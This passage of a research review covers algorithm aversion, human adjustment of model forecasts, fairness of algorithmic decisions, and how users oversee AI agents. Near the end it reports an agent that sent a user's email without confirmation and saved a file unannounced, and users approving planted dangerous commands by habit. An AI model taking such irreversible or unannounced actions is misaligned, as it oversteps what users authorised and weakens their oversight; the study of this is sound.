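This is compatible with Castelo and colleagues' argument that objectivity matters because it changes how effective people expect an algorithm to be. It suggests that acceptance depends on this expectation, so people may accept an algorithm for an emotional task if they believe it is good at it.

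Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, when studies measured attitudes rather than behavior, and in countries with low unemployment. MIT quotes Lu's explanation for the unemployment result, which is that people who worry about AI replacing them are less likely to embrace it. This is plausible, but a comparison of countries cannot show that the people who worry are the ones who resist AI.

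### Raters and participants

The framework is about what people believe when they choose, but the capability ratings came from coders rather than the people choosing. The main uncertainty in the result is how closely the coders' ratings match what those people believed.

The coders may have known of more capable machines than the participants did. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely used, but the meta-analysis appeared in 2025. A coder might give a high capability rating to automated advice on a task that participants in 2003 had never seen a computer do well. The participants' aversion would then count as aversion to a capable AI, even though they had not thought it capable.

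People in different roles can also see the same task differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees sorting résumés as impersonal work that AI does better, and an applicant who sees the application as very personal. A single rating for "screening résumés" cannot be right for both. A single rating for a context also cannot capture how an experiment changes people's beliefs within it. In the stock-index experiment, a few sentences about art and emotions nearly doubled reliance on the algorithm for a task that seemed subjective.

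Errors of these kinds would usually blur the differences among the four combinations, so the true pattern could be sharper than it appears in the table. Coders' own feelings would exaggerate the pattern if they affected the ratings. For example, a coder who feels uneasy about AI therapists may rate them as less capable because of that unease. If participants share the feeling, the rating will predict their aversion without causing it.

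There is some evidence that outsiders can roughly reproduce participants' views. Bo and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate their trust in humans and algorithms at the tasks that Castelo and colleagues had used. The models' ratings favored the same side as the human participants' in 22 and 21 of the 26 tasks, respectively, and the trust gaps correlated at 0.61 and 0.75. The models' ratings therefore captured about 37% and 56% of the variation between tasks, which is enough to sort tasks into broad groups but not to place each one correctly.

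Trust ratings may also fail to predict choices. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that all eight language models they tested rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when given ten predictions from each source and told to bet on one, the models disproportionately chose the algorithm, sometimes even when it had the worse record. This result may not apply to people, who erred in the other direction in the 2015 forecasting experiments.

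Those forecasting experiments are also the hardest for the framework to explain, because they recorded participants' own beliefs. Ranking states by number of airline passengers needs no personalization, and people expected the model to make more exact forecasts than they would. They should have preferred the model under the framework, but most of those who had watched it make errors bet on their own forecasts.

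### What people believe and what AI can do

In medicine, the gap between how well people think algorithms perform and how well they actually do has become very large. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, in which the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

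The hypothetical patient above needed a lead of 5 or 10 percentage points before choosing the AI. A lead of 47 points, or even 33, would outweigh a dislike several times as strong, if the patient knew about the lead and believed it. Most patients who choose a doctor over such a system do not know how accurate it is, so they are probably not weighing its accuracy against their dislike of it.

A refusal could still be reasonable. Simulated cases leave out the physical examination, and a generalist could normally refer a very hard case to a specialist. Patients may also want comfort, or someone accountable for the result. These are good reasons to want a doctor involved, but weaker reasons to want the doctor to diagnose without the system.

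Beliefs about personal tasks may also be out of date. The AI that interviewed people about their taste in images outperformed humans at assessing how much an individual would like a picture. Uniqueness neglect is the concern that a machine cannot take account of what is particular to a person, and it implies that such a subjective, personal task should be among the last at which a machine could do better than humans.

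Ordinary experience may not correct such beliefs quickly. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when people love a piece of AI-generated art, they think a human made it. If people usually explain work they admire this way, the best AI work will raise their opinion of human artists, and only work they recognize as a machine's will affect their opinion of AI. The same thing could happen with any unlabeled output, such as a well-written letter.

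Overall resistance to algorithms appears to be weakening. Zehnle and colleagues found a small average preference for humans among 76,142 participants (an effect of −0.21) and describe consumers' resistance as rapidly evolving. Li and colleagues describe reluctance to accept AI as small and decreasing. Bo and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found the public's trust in algorithms shifted as AI became more capable.

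Falling resistance to AI is only indirect evidence that people think it is more capable. They could also accept it more because they have grown used to it, or because recent experiments ask about easier tasks. The ratings Castelo and colleagues collected for 26 tasks would be a good baseline for separating these explanations. Researchers could ask people today to rate the same tasks, using the same wording, and also to rate how well a human and an AI would do each one. They could then check whether trust had risen most for the tasks where people's opinion of AI had improved most.

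## Human involvement: forecasts that people may adjust or check

In the 2015 forecasting experiments, participants who chose the model had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Many who had seen the model make errors chose their own forecasts instead, even though these were less accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested whether more people would use an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts a little.

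### Small adjustments

Participants estimated the percentile ranks of real US high school students on a standardized math test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socioeconomic status and the student's favorite subject. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and participants learned in advance that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, some participants chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for 20 students, knowing that they could not change the model's. Others had the same choice but could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, or could replace any 10 of the 20. Participants earned a $5 bonus if the forecasts they used were off by an average of 5 percentiles or less, and $1 less for each additional 5 percentiles of error.

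When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% among those who could replace half of the forecasts.

Participants in another group did not have to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. They saw all the model's forecasts, could use them however they liked, and changed them by 8.2 percentiles on average. People who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's ended up much further from it. In the group that could not make changes, the difference was 18.7 percentiles. Seeing a forecast first apparently keeps people close to it even when they are free to ignore it.

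An online experiment with 816 people then varied how far participants could move each forecast:

| Permitted adjustment, in percentiles | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts raised the share who chose to use it by more than 20 percentage points, but cutting the maximum adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to that share. In both experiments, participants who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than those who could not, because more of them used the model.

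### Why the size of the adjustment mattered little

Moving every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error only from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. The online experiment paid $0.50 for an average error of up to 5 percentiles and $0.10 less for each further 5, so both errors would earn $0.20. Wanting a bigger bonus is therefore a poor explanation for the rise from 47% to 68%, unless participants misjudged what such small changes could do.

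Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care much less about how much. The study's design may also have made participants less sensitive to the limit on adjustments, because each of them learned about only one limit. A limit of 2 percentiles might have seemed restrictive to someone who knew that others could adjust by 10.

Participants may also have taken the limit as a hint about how much adjustment was sensible. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average, so one would expect those with a limit of 2 to use nearly all of it, but they used only two-thirds. The results are also weak evidence about limits outside this range. More people might choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts by 20 percentiles, and fewer might if they could adjust them by only 1.

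People seem to want control over any forecast they commit to, whether it comes from an algorithm or another person. In a further experiment, about 2,000 people could use forecasts from either a model or another person, both with a stated average error of 17.5 percentiles. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Participants in the investing and dating experiments similarly resisted both human and algorithmic deciders. Adjustment increased the use of algorithms but did not reduce algorithm aversion in the strict sense of preferring humans to algorithms, since the model was already more popular when forecasts could not be adjusted.

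### After a round of errors

Participants in these experiments chose before they saw how the model performed on their students. The 2015 results suggest that seeing a model make errors puts people off using it, so Dietvorst and colleagues also ran an experiment with 818 participants and two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, they randomly assigned participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely.

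People who could not change the forecasts were less satisfied with the process than those who could. People who could change them only within a limit were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely, which matters to an employer who wants staff to stay close to a good model's forecasts. The three groups differed little in their confidence that the process had worked well.

Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose whether to use their own forecasts, the model's unchanged forecasts, or the model's forecasts with adjustments in the second round. More than 80% of every group used the model in some way. Most people did not abandon the model despite knowing about its errors when they could adjust its forecasts rather than only accept or reject them completely.

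People who had adjusted the model's forecasts in the first round were also more willing to use them unchanged in the second. About 30% did so, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust them. They also thought better of the model relative to themselves. Adjusting the forecasts may have made them like the model more. A simpler possible explanation is that people who had to use the unchanged forecasts in the first round made none of their own, so they never learned how badly they would have done.

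In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who could adjust the forecasts without limit missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods, so these averages partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But participants were randomly assigned to be offered either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered the limited version made smaller errors overall. Limiting adjustments therefore seems to protect accuracy without reducing satisfaction much, at least when people have no information that the model lacks.

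### Choosing how the model is built

People can also take part earlier, while the model is being built. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an early version of a paper by Cheng and Chouldechova, distinguishes outcome control (the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions) from process control (a say in the model's development).

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) tested both process and outcome control. Letting participants choose the algorithm used to train the model reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. Participants who had both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than those who had only one. This fits the finding that a little control reduces aversion as much as a lot does, and further influence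 may add nothing once people feel they have had a say.

The reason choosing the inputs failed is less clear. One guess is that someone who removes a fact about a student may worry that this made the model worse, whereas someone who picks a training method from a list gets a complete model either way. Testing this would require comparing input choices that clearly improve the model with others that do not.

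Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the earlier experiment with paid participants recruited through the websites Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and only partly reproduced the benefits of outcome control.

Giving people control over the forecasting process may reduce accuracy less than letting them edit individual forecasts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters who could choose a model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments later. They did not always choose the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst.

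### Seeing how the model works

If people change forecasts because they do not understand them, explaining the model might make adjustments unnecessary. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) with 280 people who predicted how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour. The average was 190 bikes, and the model missed by about 80. One group could not change the model's predictions, another could move each one by up to 50 bikes, and a third could change them freely. Some people in each group also saw charts of how the model used each factor, such as temperature or time of day.

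Of the people who could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. This 23-point difference is close to the one in the original experiments, although 50 bikes is a large adjustment, equal to a quarter of average demand. About 64% of people who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not, a difference that chance could explain.

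The next table shows how many bikes participants' predictions were off by, on average.

| | Saw the charts | No charts |
|---|---|---|
| Could not change the model's predictions | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Could move them by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Could change them freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People with charts were more accurate in every row, but the overall difference was not statistically reliable. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small. The experiment was also a fairly weak test of transparency. Participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts showed how the model worked in general, not why it made a particular prediction.

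Unlike in the two-round experiment on students, participants who could adjust the model's predictions freely did not make larger errors than those whose adjustments were limited. One reason is that everyone in the free group saw the model's predictions, while 26% of those with a limit rejected the model and predicted without its help. Adjustment is also not always a sign of aversion, since 67 of the 68 participants who were more accurate than the model had access to its predictions.

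### Checking before release

A person who can adjust a forecast before submitting it can also check it. Laws often require some of this kind of human involvement. The European Union's data protection regulation, for example, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly important effects on people. One purpose of such rules is for someone to catch the machine's mistakes.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) examined both the appeal of this arrangement and its results. It used the student forecasting task and the original model with 292 people in Zurich, most of them students. Participants chose between the model's estimates and another person's, and learned that both missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected human estimates that were within 2 percentiles of the model's for every student. In one version of the experiment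 the chosen estimate was final, while in the other participants could first change it by any amount.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. Letting them check and adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised their confidence in the predictions they submitted, from 41 to 48 on a scale of 100. But those predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

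These participants changed 63% of the estimates, even though the form already had the recommended number filled in, so they were not approving everything by reflex. But they were slightly less likely to adjust an estimate that was wrong by at least 26 percentiles (60%) than one with a smaller error (64%). Their changes to the worst estimates were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

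The participants had little chance of catching the model's errors. The model is badly wrong when a student does far better or worse than the nine facts suggest. Someone who sees only the same nine facts has no reason to expect such a result, and participants got no feedback to learn from in this experiment. The finding is good evidence against having people review forecasts when they have no information to add, but weaker evidence against review by someone who could, for instance, talk to the student's teacher.

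Participants still strongly supported human checks. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### When higher uptake makes up for worse forecasts

Letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues but reduced it in the one by Sele and Chugunova. What people used when they rejected the algorithm explains much of the difference. In the Dietvorst experiments, they used their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's, so accuracy improved with each additional person who used the model. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, they received equally good estimates from another person, so higher uptake could not improve accuracy, and the adjustments reduced it.

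A simple formula covers both cases:

average error = u × (m + a) + (1 − u) × h

Here u is the share of people who use the model, m is the model's average error, a is the error that users' adjustments add, and h is the average error of people who don't use the model.

Suppose that half of a company's forecasters use a model when they cannot change its forecasts, and 70% use it when they can. The errors can come from the second round of the student experiment, with 18.2 percentiles for the unchanged model and 24.5 for people on their own. Without adjustments, the company's average error is 0.5 × 18.2 + 0.5 × 24.5 = 21.35. With them, it depends on how much damage the adjustments do:

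| Error added by adjustments (a) | Average error at 70% uptake | Change from 21.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.09 | 1.26 lower |
| 1 | 20.79 | 0.56 lower |
| 1.8 | 21.35 | none |
| 3 | 22.19 | 0.84 higher |

The break-even point is

a = (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7 × (h − m)

which is two-sevenths of the gap between the human and the model, or 1.8 percentiles here. Beyond that, the company would forecast better if it banned adjustments and accepted the lower uptake.

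In the student experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did no worse than the unchanged model, so the company would gain by offering that option. People who adjusted freely missed by about 2 percentiles more than the model, slightly past the break-even point. But the company could also show the model's forecasts to all its staff and let them decide how to use them. If everybody did as well as the people who adjusted freely, the average error would be 20.3, still better than 21.35.

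When the human alternative is as accurate as the model, as it was in Zurich, any harm from adjustments lowers overall accuracy. Adjustments there added 0.6 percentiles of error. With uptake rising from 50% to 70%, allowing such adjustments would improve overall accuracy wherever unaided people miss by more than 2.1 percentiles beyond the model's error.

The formula assumes that the people who start using the model are typical forecasters. If the holdouts are mostly good forecasters, persuading them helps less. The formula also treats all errors alike, although a company may care more about a few disastrous forecasts than about the average error.

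### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer first may also have trouble forming an independent opinion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with support they believed came from an AI system, shown either before or after they had decided for themselves. Incorrect support affected their judgments. Reviewers may also start approving everything, a particular concern with AI agents that request permission many times a day.

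Human review can nonetheless improve decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff decide which reported cases to investigate. Staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than staff who did not. The disparities were also smaller than the algorithm would have produced alone, but this is an estimate because the algorithm never made decisions by itself. These reviewers were professionals working on real cases, unlike students guessing strangers' test scores.

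### People affected by the decision

Job applicants and borrowers usually cannot adjust a forecast. For them, human involvement means that someone else decides or checks, and that person's interests may differ from theirs. Since this gives them no control, the results for people who use forecasts may not apply to them.

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people considered decisions about employees, such as promotions and layoffs, less fair when algorithms drove them than when humans made the same decisions. The finding comes from four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomized experiment with 1,654 in an organization. The researchers attribute it to what they call reductionism. People believe that an algorithm turns personal qualities into numbers and ignores the circumstances behind them, so they assume it decides on worse information.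 This resembles the worry of patients who think a medical AI will overlook what is unusual about them.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found almost no benefit from adding a person who looks at each case, although this should help if that is the objection. They told workers on Mechanical Turk about a new algorithm that would award a qualification giving access to better-paid tasks. Some read that the algorithm made the final decision, and others read that the platform's staff would then consider its decision "on a case-by-case basis". The researchers then told participants whether they had passed, a result assigned at random, and asked them to rate the fairness of the process.

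Among the 579 people in the analysis, staff review raised the rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly −0.13 to 0.31), so a large effect is unlikely. Reading that the algorithm made far more errors for some demographic groups than for others lowered the rating by 0.40 points. People's own outcomes mattered most, with failing lowering the rating by 1.04 points.

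*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study with a similar result, in which human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness but the ability to contest a decision did have one.

A recent experiment on hiring found much larger effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. Six features of the systems varied at random, including who decided and how many qualified applicants were wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

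| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

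### Why the results differ

How the studies described the human's role is probably one reason. In the hiring experiment, a human made the decision and the algorithm only advised. Newman and colleagues likewise compared human decisions with algorithmic ones. The workers in the 2020 fairness experiment read only that staff would "consider" the algorithm's decision, and may have doubted that the staff would ever overturn it. Having a human review rejections is closer to that arrangement, and job seekers valued it about half as much as having a human decide.

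The type of decision may matter too. Job candidates may think an employer should notice their personality or potential, which a calculation can easily miss. A qualification for online tasks depends mostly on a worker's record, and Mechanical Turk already used statistical models to award it. If people object to algorithms for reducing a person to numbers, they have less reason to object to one that awards this qualification.

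The difference in methods also made different results more likely. Job seekers compared two systems side by side, while each online worker saw only one. The workers judged the process after learning their own result, but the job seekers chose a system before any decision was made about them. People might care a good deal about who checks a decision before it is made, but care little once they have failed. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate the same process before and after they learn the outcome.

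The timing of human involvement also seems to matter. Xia (2023) found that people affected by algorithmic decisions preferred human review before a decision was made over human review on appeal. Appeals are cheaper for an organization because staff review only contested cases. People viewed appeals more favorably when the researcher prompted them to think analytically.

### Approval without fewer errors

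The hiring experiment also tested whether people want human checks because they expect them to correct mistakes, which would make the checks more valuable when the system makes more errors. The value of appeals, human evaluation on request and bias audits was nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, and Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt could rule out changes of more than 5 percentage points. They could not rule out a larger change in the value of having a human decide, though they found no support for the idea that it rises with the error rate.

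They suggest that applicants value these procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps because being heard by a person shows respect. That is plausible, but people may also be poor at judging how much more useful an appeal becomes as errors become more common. Participants in the student forecasting task were similarly insensitive to whether they could move a forecast by 2 percentiles or by 10.

Cutting the error rate from 30% to 10% would prevent 200 wrongful rejections for every 1,000 qualified applicants. Giving the decision to a human made a system more attractive by about as much as that cut did, even when the table listed the same error rate for both systems. Some participants may have thought the listed rate was for the AI alone and assumed that the human would lower it. Participants also weren't told how often a re-review overturns a mistake, so their answers don't show how they would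 feel about an appeal that almost never succeeds.

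## AI agents that act for their users: surveys and usage records from 2026

The job seekers in the hiring experiment chose between imagined systems. People who use AI agents make a similar choice in practice, often many times a day, and the software records it.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, for example by searching files, sending emails or running programs. The user describes a goal and the model picks an action. Software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action until it finishes or stops to ask a question. An agent with access to a bank account can pay an overdue bill instead of just explaining how to pay it, as a chatbot would.

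Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They describe five roles for the user, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mostly watches.

Agents that write software typically let users choose whether to approve each action, approve only a plan, or let the agent run without asking. The agent's role is advisory when the user approves each action, because every action is then a recommendation, and autonomous when it runs without asking. The chosen setting therefore shows which role the user has accepted, while approvals, corrections and interruptions show how involved the user is. Someone who lets an agent run without asking may still watch it closely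 and stop it often.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults with prior experience of AI about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). They also stated what they would pay for an automated version.

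| Area of life | Average amount wanted (0 to 4) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5.00 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10.00 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10.00 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10.00 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15.00 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10.00 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10.00 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5.00 |

People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Personal finance has an unremarkable average in the table, but people disagreed about it. It had the third-highest share of people who wanted to hand over everything (17.0%) and the second-highest share who wanted to hand over nothing (18.7%).

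The areas also rank differently in the two columns. People most wanted to automate travel but would pay little for it. They would pay most for help at work, where they wanted less automation than average. A study that measured acceptance by price would therefore have reached different conclusions from one that used ratings.

Trust in the AI agent best predicted how much people wanted to hand over to it. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 points more automation, after adjusting for the area of life and other answers. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the same task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point), and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling (−0.08 per point). Privacy concerns made no detectable difference.

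People trusted an agent 0.83 points more with travel than with mental health. Based on these figures, this difference in trust would account for roughly 0.4 points of the 0.89-point gap in the table, so something besides trust seems to put people off automating emotional support. The causal direction is also uncertain, since people who want to be rid of a chore may talk themselves into trusting the agent with it.

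Respondents who wanted any automation described in their own words how the AI should work. They asked for help or collaboration in about 66% of their answers, for the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%, and for both in 26%. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps authority over the important decisions.

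The evidence for the second half of that description is weaker than for the first. Respondents explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule the AI's actions in only 8.8% of their answers. The survey question was about how the AI should perform the task, not who should have the final say, so other respondents may have taken their authority for granted or not cared about it.

### An email sent without asking

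Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed people using an agent rather than asking them to imagine one. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. The files were invented, and the agent used a test email account.

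After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
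| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, though most considered the email adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their authorization.

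The researchers suggest that the email drew this reaction because it reached another person and could not be recalled. High stakes alone did not produce it. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could lower a student's grade, yet the submission check scored much like the schedule.

The agent's role also differed between tasks. In the submission check, it only named a file, which the student could inspect before doing anything with it. The email was the only task in which the agent took a final step that affected someone else. Students also thought the agent did this task worst, which could explain some of the lost trust but less easily explains why nearly all of them wanted a preview. To separate the effect of the final step from that of perceived poor performance, researchers could have the same agent send the same email with and without giving the student an hour to cancel it.

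Students also minded smaller surprises. Eight remarked that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them, though the file was harmless and useful.

### Advisers that share a user's values

People might be more willing to let an agent act if they thought it shared their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people in the US and the UK. Participants completed a questionnaire measuring what they valued, such as caring for friends or achieving success. They then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers that the researchers had tailored to their questionnaire answers.

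One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who valued friendship above achievement, the three advisers replied as follows:

- The adviser that matched both decision and reasons recommended the party, because being there shows care.
- The adviser that matched only the decision recommended the party, because it would strengthen the person's reputation.
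- The adviser that matched only the reasons recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. People may seek advice partly to hear a case for the other option, and may listen more readily when that case appeals to something they care about. But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire and never asked for it directly, so the adviser that supposedly disagreed may sometimes have recommended what the participant wanted.

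Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and could now refuse all three. They refused in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

The 26-point difference between consulting and acting is good evidence that an algorithm's role affects whether people accept it, because both questions covered the same six tasks, including answering an apology and screening job candidates. The drafting question used other tasks. The 26-point difference does not show algorithm aversion, because Park and colleagues did not offer a human who could act instead, and people in the experiments on investing and dating also disliked losing the final say to a human expert.

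Participants who would let an adviser act chose each of the three about a third of the time, so sharing a participant's values gave an adviser little advantage. They may have had too little information, because they had to choose without seeing how any adviser would handle the new task. People with strong priorities were more likely to refuse to accept a draft. The refusal rate was 41% in the third of participants whose values differed most in importance and 16% in the third whose values differed least.

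Even so, participants were willing to let some adviser act in 62% of cases. Their answers had no consequences, because no adviser was actually going to send a message or reject a job candidate.

### What users of a coding agent do

Usage records show what people do when an agent's actions have consequences. The largest published set comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting.

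According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

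Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving its actions, and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked.

Interruptions may have risen partly because a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next request, while a user who has turned off the requests has to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same figures, stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns, so the figures can be read either way. The records do not show whether interrupting improved the work, and in some forecasting experiments people's adjustments made the results worse.

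A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This observed behavior is close to the bounded autonomy that survey respondents described.

Users who knew more about the task accepted more work per instruction. A typical message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. This differs from the national security professionals, who gave little weight to any advice. Experts using an agent may lose less control by handing over the execution, because they can say exactly what they want and check the result. But Anthropic used its own model to rate expertise from the transcripts, partly by how precisely people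 gave directions. Precise directions may keep an agent working longer regardless of the user's expertise, which would explain some of the difference.

### Who is still there after 750 sessions

The records compare users at different levels of experience, so the rise from 20% to over 40% does not necessarily mean that people learn to trust the agent. Those who reach 750 sessions are an unusual group. The figures appeared on 18 February 2026 and cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

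Self-selection alone could double the share of users who let an agent run without approving each action. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, of whom 200 always let it run and 800 always approve each action. If all 200 keep using it heavily but only 300 of the others do, the share who let it run rises from 20% (200 of 1,000) to 40% (200 of 500), although nobody has changed their setting. People who dislike approving each action have a good reason to change the setting or stop using the product.

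Everyone started with manual approval by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from people who wanted more autonomy all along but took a while to find the option. Following the same users over time would deal with self-selection, and assigning the starting setting at random would show how much the default matters.

### Approval by habit

Even users who keep manual approval on may give little thought to each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic suggests that many people approve the single requests by reflex.

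A high approval rate cannot show this by itself. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%. The contrast with plans is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan contains many steps. If a user objects to any one step with a probability of 3%, and the objections are independent, then

chance of rejecting a plan with n steps = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

For a 16-step plan, this gives 39%, the rate Anthropic reported. Real objections are not independent, and people often reject a plan because they dislike the whole approach. Even so, users could reject far more plans than actions without examining plans any more carefully.

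Better evidence comes from requests that people ought to refuse. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among the approval requests they received.

Many users also choose to receive fewer permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These users have deliberately given the agent an autonomous role. Someone who approves every request without reading it has given the agent much the same role in practice, although the setting still makes it look like an adviser.

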